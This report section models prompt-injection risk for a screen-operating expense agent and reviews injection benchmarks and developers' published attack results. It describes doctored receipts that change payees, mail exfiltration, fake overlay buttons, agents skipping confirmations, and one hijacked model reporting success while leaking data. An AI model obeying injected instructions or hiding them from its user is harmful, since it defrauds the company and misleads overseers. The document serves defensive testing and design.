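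*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers, concentrates on agents that work through a screen, unlike OWASP's list and MAESTRO. The researchers tested mainly OpenAI's Operator and identified seven classes of risk. These include deceptive interfaces, confirmation steps that an agent skips, harmless-looking actions that together run an attacker's code, and leaks of the agent's reasoning, which an attacker could use to predict its next step.

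Jones and colleagues assume a remote attacker who can control web pages, files and screen layout but cannot touch the model or the agent's platform. The agent works in the user's logged-in session, without a new login between tasks. This setup closely matches the expense agent's. The classes do not determine which risk would cost a given company most, so they work best as an extra checklist for step 4, with attack trees used to rank the risks.

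### The expense agent at levels 2, 4 and 5

A worked example can separate the effect of supervision from that of permissions. All the numbers in it are illustrative. The model, tools and permissions stay the same at all three levels, and the example makes these assumptions:

- Each year, 20 doctored receipts try to change the employee's bank details, and 20 other messages try to make the agent copy the mailbox to an outside website. Each has a 1% chance of misleading the model.
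- A false payee costs €200 a week until somebody notices. A copied mailbox costs €20,000.
- The agent misreads five amounts a year. Each error costs an average of €100 if nobody catches it.
- At level 2, the employee works alongside the agent every week and notices 80% of problems.
- At level 4, the employee approves claims and changes to bank details every week and notices 30% of problems, but doesn't see the agent reading mail or browsing.
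- At level 5, the employee reads a monthly summary and notices a false payee 30% of the time. Nobody corrects the misread amounts.

The exposure formula gives the chance of at least one successful attack in a year. The last column keeps the agent at level 5 but gives it fewer permissions. It has its own portal account, which cannot change bank details. It can read a folder of receipts instead of the mailbox, and if someone copied that folder, the company would lose only €500. The portal rejects any claim above €300 from this account, so the employee files larger claims by hand. That reduces the average cost of a misread amount to €40.

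| Illustrative figures | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5, fewer permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False payee: chance in a year | 4% | 13% | 18% | 0% |
| False payee: average time to detection | 5 days | 20 days | 86 days | – |
| False payee: loss if it happens | €150 | €567 | €2,456 | – |
| Copied mailbox or folder: chance in a year | 4% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Copied mailbox or folder: loss if it happens | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 | €500 |
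| Misread amounts that nobody catches | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Expected loss per year** | | | | |
| False payee | €6 | €74 | €447 | €0 |
| Copied mailbox or folder | €785 | €3,642 | €3,642 | €91 |
| Misread amounts | €100 | €350 | €500 | €200 |
| Total | €891 | €4,066 | €4,589 | €291 |

For the false payee, slower detection matters more than the higher chance of an attack succeeding. From level 2 to level 5, the chance rises four to five times, while the loss from a successful attack rises 16 times. A company that wants to keep the agent at level 5 could therefore benefit a lot from automatically notifying the employee whenever the bank details change.

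For the mailbox, level 4 is no better than level 5, because copying it does not trigger an approval.

The level 5 agent with fewer permissions has a lower expected loss than the level 2 agent with full permissions. But if a copy of the mailbox cost the company less than about €4,700, the level 2 agent would have the lower expected loss. Supervision would still help after the company reduced the permissions, lowering the expected loss from €291 a year at level 5 to about €60 at level 2. But if watching the agent took an hour a week at €30 an hour, the company would spend about €1,500 a year to save €231.

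A small firm that could not survive a €20,000 loss should pay more attention to the 18% chance than to the average of €3,642. The example counts at most one successful attack of each kind per year and treats the attempts as independent. The order of the columns would stay the same under many changes to the numbers, but a company should check this with its own estimates before relying on it.

### Choosing limits by reversibility and reach

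The example suggests some limits, and the choice between them depends mainly on each action's reversibility and reach. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how much time, money or effort that would take. Reach is which people, accounts and systems the action can affect if it goes wrong. The six agencies similarly recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

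| | Small reach | Large reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Allow it and keep a log, as for saving a draft claim | Limit the rate or delay it, as for changing a category that all claims use |
| **Hard to undo** | Require approval or set a low cap, as for paying one claim | Remove the permission, as for deleting the company's expense records |

Giving the expense agent its own login reduces its reach, because the portal can then block it from changing bank details and record its actions under its own name. The agencies describe what can happen otherwise, using the example of a procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent, and the logs look normal because every action comes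 from a trusted account.

A spending cap limits the worst-case loss. If the agent can pay out at most €300 a week and a problem takes 12 weeks to find, the loss cannot exceed €3,600. The cap has to apply to the weekly total rather than to each claim, because an attacker could split a €1,200 claim into four. It also has to leave room for ordinary claims, so it offers little protection against an attacker who diverts the payments for those claims to another account.

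An isolated browser session is a fresh browser profile that is logged in to the expense portal and cannot open other sites. In that session, a hijacked agent would have no mailbox to copy and nowhere to send stolen data. As the OpenClaw case showed, this works only if the agent cannot use its other tools to bypass the isolation.

Delayed execution holds an action for a set time before it takes effect. This prevents harm only if someone reviews the action during the delay and stops it when it is wrong. If each review catches 30% of false payments, two independent reviews during the delay will stop 51%. A three-day delay will usually achieve nothing if the employee only reads a monthly summary.

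A company should also check that the agent cannot destroy what the company would use to undo the agent's actions. A backup, for example, makes deletion reversible only if the agent's account cannot alter or delete the backup. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation, according to the chief executive's account in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

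### Least privilege and least agency

Separate accounts and isolated sessions follow the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each program should have only the access it needs. OWASP's list of agent risks adds a principle of least agency, under which an agent should have only as much freedom to decide and act as its task requires, and a task that requires none should be done without an agent.

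Least privilege and least agency can lead to different changes. Suppose the expense agent already has only the access it needs to do its job. Least privilege then gives no reason to prefer level 4 to level 5, because both versions use the same account. Under least agency, the agent should submit claims unsupervised only if the task requires it. If employees file two claims a month, it probably doesn't, and approving the claims takes them little time.

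Applying least agency can also mean choosing ordinary software over a person. A fixed-step version of the expense agent needs almost the same access but cannot choose what happens next. The six agencies also suggest that simplifying or eliminating a repetitive task may carry less risk than giving it to an agent. For example, a company that pays a flat daily meal allowance doesn't need anyone to read restaurant receipts.

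### Approving only irreversible actions

IT-Online's *Kaspersky issues guidelines on securing AI agents* (2026) reports that Kaspersky recommends explicit human confirmation for any irreversible action. It also recommends isolating components and blocking tool calls by default, so a company that wants fewer interruptions would not meet the guidelines by requiring approval for irreversible actions and leaving the agent otherwise unrestricted.

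The shorter rule is fairly easy to apply when an agent calls named functions. An engineer can mark "pay invoice" as irreversible and "save draft" as reversible, and the software can identify which one the agent calls. An agent that works through a screen sends only a click at certain coordinates, so the software that carries out the click cannot distinguish saving a draft from sending a payment.

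The button's label can also be misleading. Jones and colleagues found that computer-use agents do not check whether a button does what its label suggests. They also act on screenshots that may be out of date. An attacker can place a false button over a real one, or change the page between the screenshot and the click. The agent would then mistakenly report a harmless action, and no approval request would appear.

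Small steps can also combine into something irreversible. Jones and colleagues describe how an agent can end up running an attacker's code by downloading a script, saving it to disk and opening a developer tool, each of which looks harmless. The expense agent might copy a client's address from an email and paste it into the comment box of an outside website. If the site saves text as the agent types, the address has already left the company, even though both steps looked reversible because the employee could clear the box.

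Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. Suppose the agent submits ten false claims of €90 during a month. The finance department can recall each one until the payroll run, so none of them triggers an approval. If nobody recalls them before the run, the company loses €900.

Another weakness is letting the agent decide which actions need approval. Jones and colleagues induced agents to skip confirmation steps or treat risky actions as harmless. The six agencies therefore advise that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person must approve an action. That person also needs to see what the action will really do. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an approval screen that reads "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a live database directly.

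A better version of the rule applies the check where the effect occurs. The expense portal can recognise a request to submit a claim whichever button the agent clicked and however it interpreted that button. The portal can also total the month's claims and require approval once they pass a limit. Sending data to an outside site should count as irreversible, because the sender cannot ensure that every copy is deleted.

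This is harder on websites that the company doesn't control. A program between the browser and the internet can hold outgoing requests, but it often cannot determine what a request will do. If it treats every unknown request as irreversible, the employee gets many prompts and may stop reading them. Restricting the agent to a few known sites would usually work better. For the expense agent, a person would then approve only payments above the cap and changes to the payee. The software would block transfers to new sites without asking anyone.

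The evidence for this version is mostly indirect. Tests by Jones and colleagues show that confirmation steps could fail in 2025 products, but newer agents may behave differently. The agencies' guidance contains no trials that compare approval rules. The argument for checking effects at the portal instead of clicks on the screen is based mainly on the information available to each piece of software, which does not depend on how well the model behaves.

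### When to review the model again

A threat model goes out of date when one of its assumptions fails. The procurement agent in the agencies' example became dangerous partly because the company never reviewed its permissions after deployment, while other agents came to rely on its output. For the expense agent, the following events should lead to a new review:

- The company changes the model, the tools, the permissions or the level of autonomy.
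- The portal changes its forms or the way it handles payments.
- Another agent starts to send requests to the expense agent or to act on its claims.
- The approval log indicates that employees approve claims without opening the receipts.
- Hostile receipts arrive more often, or problems take longer to find, than the team assumed.
- The agent takes an action that nobody authorised, even if it causes no loss.

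The last of these needs a careful definition. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that in October 2026 three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects, in the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, and that the recommended monitoring does not cover the accounts and access tokens through which agents act.

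He has a commercial interest in wider monitoring, and the US document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. A narrow definition may suit a laboratory that wants to study what its models do without an attacker. It would not suit the expense team, because a doctored receipt that changed the payee would not count as an incident. The team should define an incident by what the agent did, whatever the cause. After an incident, it should return the agent to level 4 or narrower permissions until the review is complete.

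## Testing an agent at the level of autonomy it will have

After an incident, a company that wants to return its expense agent to level 5 should first test it at level 5. The usual prompt injection test runs the agent alone and measures the attack success rate. It doesn't measure whether an employee would have stopped the attack at level 4, or how long the attack would have gone unnoticed at level 5.

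### What an attack success rate leaves out

The *AgentHijack* tests followed each attack from the model's output to the finished harm. A test of supervision has to start earlier, with whether the agent saw the attack at all, and it has to record whether anyone stopped it. Suppose a tester sends the expense agent 100 receipts with a false notice about bank details, and the employee must approve any change of payee. The agent reads 90 of the notices and tries to change the payee in 18 cases. The employee rejects six of these changes, and the agent bungles another three by clicking in the wrong place. That leaves nine completed changes:

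100 × 0.9 seen × 0.2 attempted × 2/3 not stopped × 3/4 completed = 9

A success rate of 9% measures the harm but not what prevented more of it. Without the employee, 13 or 14 changes would have gone through. If the developer also fixed the agent's clicking errors, all 18 would have.

A benchmark can go wrong at several of these steps and still produce believable figures. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited one benchmark for agents that handle email, files and a database through text, and found four faults.

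| Fault in the benchmark | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| The software planted an attack only if a description matched one of four fixed phrases | 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent, but all 43 counted as trials |
| The scorer counted any use of a tool that the attacker wanted the agent to use | An agent that queried the database for its user could count as hijacked |
| All tasks shared one small set of emails and files | Agents failed harmless tasks because files were missing, and the defence got the blame |
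| The software saved only percentages | Nobody could check the figures against the agents' actions |

Shaw then scored the same 258 recorded runs, which cover 43 attacks under six combinations of model and defence, in two ways. Counting any use of the attacker's chosen tool as a success gave 56 successful runs (21.7%). Checking what the agent did with the tool, such as where it sent an email, reduced that to three (1.2%). All three were attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, apparently the same attack in three of the model's four configurations.

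The small open model Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 62.8% on the faulty benchmark. On the corrected one, it followed none of the 43 attacks, although it opened the malicious text in 41 cases and finished the harmless part of the task 72% of the time. The correction changed the attacks as well as the scoring, since most of the original attacks had never reached the model. Shaw warns that this result does not show that the model is safe, because the attacks were fixed in advance and an attacker could adapt them. Another model could not call a tool in any of ten simple tasks. Shaw sensibly treats its security as unmeasurable, because it could not have carried out an attack.

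The audit covered one benchmark and no images, so a test for a screen agent needs its own version of the corrections. The tester should confirm that the notice was legible in a screenshot the model received, because it may have been below the visible part of the page. The tester should judge success by the payee stored in the portal, not by whether the agent opened the page for bank details.

Shaw also checked whether a hijacked agent tells its user. GPT-5.6 Terra sent out the attacker's data and reported only that it had finished the task. One case can't establish a rate, but it is a reason not to rely on the agent's summary to reveal an attack at level 5.

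### Why published results conflict

Better scoring does not remove all the disagreement between tests. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. But the same two models often obeyed malicious skills, which are instruction files that a coding agent loads before it starts work.

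*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents working in a terminal and concluded that newer models are not consistently more robust. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), coding agents controlled a robot arm, and GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% to 94% of cases, depending on how much reasoning it did.

These tests differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

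| Test | Task | Source of the harm | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saban, browser | Forms, email, banking and shopping on eight test sites | Hand-written instructions on the page | The agent carried out the instruction | 0 of 140 |
| Saban, coding | Ordinary programming work | Hand-written malicious skills | A language model judged that the agent had done the specified harm | Up to 40 of 40 for Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 for GPT-5.4 |
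| *INFUSE* | 40 long tasks in a terminal | Instructions planted in files, filenames and program output | A language model judged that the attack had influenced the agent's actions | 3.2% to 41.9%, depending on the model |
| Sun and Zhang | 36 tasks with a robot arm | Accidents, malicious users and injected instructions | People judged from video and the final scene that the outcome was unsafe | 72% to 94% for GPT-6 Astra |

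The robot-arm percentages combine three kinds of case, and only the third is prompt injection. In the first, a user innocently asks for something dangerous, such as wiping a power strip with a cloth that turns out to be wet. In the second, the user wants harm. In the third, an outsider plants instructions, for instance in an email. Sun and Zhang give percentages, which correspond to the following counts.

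| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Accidents | Malicious users | Injected instructions | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 17 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 | 72.2% |
| Medium | 13 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 | 75.0% |
| High | 16 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 | 94.3% |

Injection succeeded about equally often at every setting, so the overall rise comes from the accidents and the malicious users. However, there were only 11 injection cases, so the true injection success rate could be anywhere from roughly 50% to nearly 100%. One malicious case also seems to be missing from the high setting.

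No model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded case. The cases that ended safely did so because the agent failed to carry out the harm, and more reasoning probably made it more competent. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks without injection on a real robot arm, once each, and all five ended in the harmful outcome.

In one of their simulated attacks, an email tells the agent to press Enter while the computer is showing a dialogue box that would install malicious software. The agent's robot arm presses the physical key, giving the confirmation that was supposed to come from a person. An on-screen approval prompt therefore can't ensure human supervision if the robot can reach the keyboard.

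GPT-5.4 appears in three of the tests, so the choice of model cannot explain the other differences. It resisted every browser attack that Saban counted, but followed the most effective malicious skill 79% of the time. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against it in 12.6% of runs according to the judge and 19.6% according to fixed checks on files and network requests.

Saban suggests that developers have trained their models heavily against browser attacks and much less against malicious skills. That is plausible, but a skill is also meant to tell the agent what to do, whereas a web page is something the user asks it to read. Saban replies that a stranger may have written either one. This is a fair point about the danger, but it doesn't make malicious skills as easy to resist as malicious pages.

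The 100% result for Sonnet 4.6 also depends on a single template, a long checklist with a malicious script in its first step. Two other templates failed in all 80 attempts. Coding agents are not always more vulnerable than screen-operating agents. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, while a single attempt against it as a screen-operating agent succeeded 17.8% of the time.

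The attackers in these tests also differed in skill. Earlier studies of browser agents reported success rates of 42% to 98%, often with attack text that a program had optimised. Saban could not reuse most of that text because the researchers had not released it, so the benchmark contains hand-written approximations based on their descriptions. Models may have learned to reject this familiar wording but not the originals.

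Saban's main browser test gave the agent the page's text along with screenshots. A smaller test used the public pages from VPI-Bench, where the attack reaches the agent through the picture. Each model started to pursue the attacker's goal in 3 of 25 runs. Pop-ups worked once in 30 attempts, but malicious emails and chat messages worked 5 times in 20 (25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 49%). Most of the agents that pursued the attacker's goal got no further than the login page of an outside site, so the 25% measures attempts rather than completed harm. For an expense agent that opens email, the email and chat result is more relevant than the zero result.

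The *INFUSE* conclusion about newer models is accurate but easy to overstate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a much higher attack success rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (41.9% compared with 17.6%), but GPT-5.4 had a lower rate than GPT-5 (12.6% compared with 26.3%). Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. When Nguyen, Guo and colleagues compared the judge with people, they also found that it tended to miss successful attacks. The test did not include Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

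Their most useful experiment for a company changed only the software around the model. They took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple agent from the main test, and ran them again in the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Part of the drop may be chance, because combinations chosen for having succeeded once will not all succeed twice. Even so, a company should test the product it will deploy rather than rely on an attack success rate measured with the same model in a different agent.

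### What zero successes in 140 attempts permits

If each attack succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance of seeing no successes in 140 attempts is (1 − *s*)¹⁴⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *s* at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

*s* = 1 − 0.025^(1/140) ≈ 2.6%

The simpler rule of 3/*n* allows a 5% chance instead and gives about 2.1%. At 2.6%, the exposure formula gives the following chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts:

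1 − (1 − 0.026)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 93%

This is the highest probability compatible with the test, and the true probability could be close to zero. A company therefore can't tell from the result whether its agent would resist all 100 hostile receipts or almost certainly fail on at least one. To bring the upper limit for 100 receipts below 10%, a tester would need about 3,500 independent attempts without a successful attack.

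The 140 runs also provide slightly less evidence than that. Saban's totals add up to 140 only if they include four runs with no attack, so there were at most 136 attacks. These were split between two models, with at most 80 against Sonnet 4.6 and 56 against GPT-5.4, which gives separate upper limits of about 4.5% and 6.4%. Several of the attacks used the same few tasks, so they were not fully independent.

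Saban also excluded one banking task because its scorer expected an out-of-date account balance. On that task, each model stopped early after a banner claimed that the task was already complete. The scorer's error is a good reason to distrust the task-completion scores, but it doesn't obviously affect whether the models obeyed the banner. With the task included, Saban reports 2 successful attacks in 158 runs, with an upper limit of 4.5% on the success rate. At that limit, 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success, though the only harm in these two cases was an unfinished task.

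Even these limits are less reliable against an adaptive attacker. The calculation treats future attacks as random draws from the same collection as the tested ones, but an attacker who sees 140 templates fail will try something else. More runs of the old templates would lower the calculated limit but provide no evidence about new attacks.

Saban tried an automated attacker that adds random text to a template and keeps whatever works best. All 100 attempts failed, but the attacker had only five for each combination of task and template. Its only feedback was whether an attempt succeeded, and since none did, it had nothing to learn from. Saban calls the result a ceiling in one place and a floor in another. A floor is the better description, since an attacker with more time could only do better. Anthropic's adaptive test of Sonnet 4.6, which Saban cites, found successful attacks in 1.29% of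 scenarios.

### Repeated attempts and developers' own results

Some developers now publish success rates for attackers who try more than once. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Gray Swan is a security company that runs attack benchmarks. The last column shows the success rate that the exposure formula would predict from the rate for one attempt.

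| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen agent without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

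The formula overestimates the risk in every row, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts still help the attacker a great deal. For Opus 5, an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed with 15 attempts as with one. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 to 57.1%, which would still be a high risk for a company whose attackers can send 200 emails.

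Opus 5 was the most robust model in this comparison. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. If the scenarios were independent, the same calculation as for Saban's test gives an upper limit of 2.8% on the attack success rate, so the headline is too optimistic.

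According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. But of the models evaluated, it refused malicious requests from its own user least often. A company worried about dishonest employees should therefore test separately whether the agent refuses such requests.

Cheaper models matter too, because companies are likely to use them for repetitive work such as expenses. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, which the expense agent relies on. Most of these tests left out the additional safeguards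 Anthropic uses in its products.

OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is lower than the 20.0% in the Gray Swan comparison, but OpenAI used its own automated attacker and averaged over individual attacks instead of allowing 15 attempts.

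Even a single test can give different success rates depending on whether the tester counts attempts or environments. In an older browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the share of attempts that succeeded. If there were 100 environments, a rate of 1% could mean that the attacker succeeded once in every environment, or 100 times in a single one. An agent with the first result is vulnerable everywhere, while the second result points to one serious fault that the developer might be able to fix.

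A buyer may not find a comparable figure. VentureBeat compared four developers as of June 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI had published them only for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and Google had published none for Gemini.

### A test that varies only the supervision

A company could test what supervision contributes by randomly assigning employees to work with the same expense agent at level 2, 4 or 5. The model version, claims, permissions and hostile receipts would be identical in all three groups. The company could add a fourth group with an automatic check in place of the employee's approval. Keeping permissions fixed may take some work, because products often change permissions and supervision together, as OpenAI's Atlas browser did when the user switched on Agent Mode.

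The hostile receipts should be rare and the test should last several weeks, since people become less careful with repetition. Employees should know that they are in a study but not what it measures. The test should also use a closed copy of the mailbox and portal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says the cases it has found had minimal impact, but a test meant to provoke false payments should not rely on the impact being small.

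The testers would record eight things for each group.

| Measure | For the expense agent |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Share of hostile receipts that were legible in a screenshot the model received |
| Attempted harm | Share that led the agent to start changing a payee or copying mail |
| Completed harm | Share that left a false payee, a payment or copied data in the test systems |
| Time to detection | Time from the first harmful action until a person or program reports it |
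| Reversibility | Share of the loss that staff can recover, and how long recovery takes |
| Reach | Number of people, accounts and files that the attack affected |
| Useful work | Share of harmless claims that the agent files correctly and on time |
| Interventions | Number of interruptions, and the minutes that employees spend on them |

Without the last two measures, an agent that asks about everything and finishes nothing could look successful because it would do very little harm. Completion with at most *k* interventions combines the two measures in one figure.

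Average time to detection leaves out attacks that are still undetected when the test ends. Suppose level 5 employees find two of ten false payees after an average of five days and miss the other eight for the whole month. That average would make their supervision look quick. Reporting the share of all attacks found within one day, one week and one month is better because it counts the missed ones.

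Testing robust models also requires many more attacks. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attacks per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 35%. By the same method, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 attacks per group. Few companies could run a test that large with human participants, and attacks would no longer be rare in it.

The testers can avoid this by scripting the hijack. At a chosen moment, the software replaces the agent's next action with the attacker's, so every employee faces the same false change of payee. If employees stopped 80% of these changes at one level and 30% at another, about 15 independent trials at each level would usually reveal the difference. The testers let the harm continue inside the closed copy until somebody notices it, which extends the habituation tests that Hsu and colleagues propose.

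A separate test without people could then estimate how often the model attempts the harm. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of completed harm. This estimate will be too low if the notices that deceive the model also tend to deceive people, which is likely for a polished imitation of the company's messages. The scripted version also doesn't measure how the agent responds to supervision. In AISI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. A smaller test with real hijacks would still be needed to check the estimate.

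### Evaluations with a user present

Feng and colleagues proposed a related method called assisted evaluation, in which a standby user helps the agent when necessary. The tester first chooses a pass mark *T*, then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches *T*, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user gives approvals and rejections, as at level 4, and the agent tries again.
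3. The user becomes more involved in each further round, first as a consultant and then as a collaborator, until the agent reaches *T*.
4. The tester uses a log of the user's involvement to assign the level.

Suppose *T* is 95% and the expense agent correctly files 88% of claims alone, 93% with approvals and 96% when it can consult the employee. It would be at level 3. Five rounds of testing are expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down. Another AI agent can also act as the standby user, which would cost less but would not reproduce a tired employee's inattention.

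The method has two weaknesses as a security test. First, it can give the same level to an agent that makes too many mistakes alone and to one that stops because its developer requires approval. The difference matters for a threat model because the first agent will go ahead unless somebody intervenes. Second, the tasks contain no attacks, so an agent could reach level 5 by filing 96% of ordinary claims correctly even if it followed the instructions in every hostile receipt. A tester could fix the second weakness by including attacks and setting a limit on completed harm alongside *T*. The company would then use the agent at a given level only if it met both conditions at that level.

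Feng and colleagues present the method as an early idea and report no results from it, but researchers have tried several other parts of the supervision test.

| Part of the design | Closest trial | What the trial lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with and without an automatic check | OpenAI's computer-use test with and without its Auto-Review feature | Human supervision |
| The same dangerous action shown to many people | Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers of coding agents | A visual agent, and a comparison of user roles |
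| The same model, task and attack in different software | The repeated attacks in *INFUSE* | A deliberate change in supervision |
| Useful work set against interventions | Kolluri and colleagues' tests of Prudentia | Real people giving the approvals |

The first of these comes closest to isolating the effect of a check. According to Tenten, a website for developers that summarises OpenAI's system card, unintended behaviour fell with Auto-Review from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a secondary account of a company's test of its own products, and it covers unintended behaviour in general rather than attacks. If the figures are right, the same check removed about four fifths of the unintended behaviour for one model and a quarter for the other. A company that measures a check's value should therefore do so again when it changes the model.

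None of these trials compared people as collaborators, approvers and observers of the same visual agent under attack. They also did not measure how long a completed attack lasted, how many people it reached or how much of the damage staff could undo. Levels 4 and 5 should differ most on these three measures, which a company can collect by running scripted hijacks in a copy of its own expense portal.
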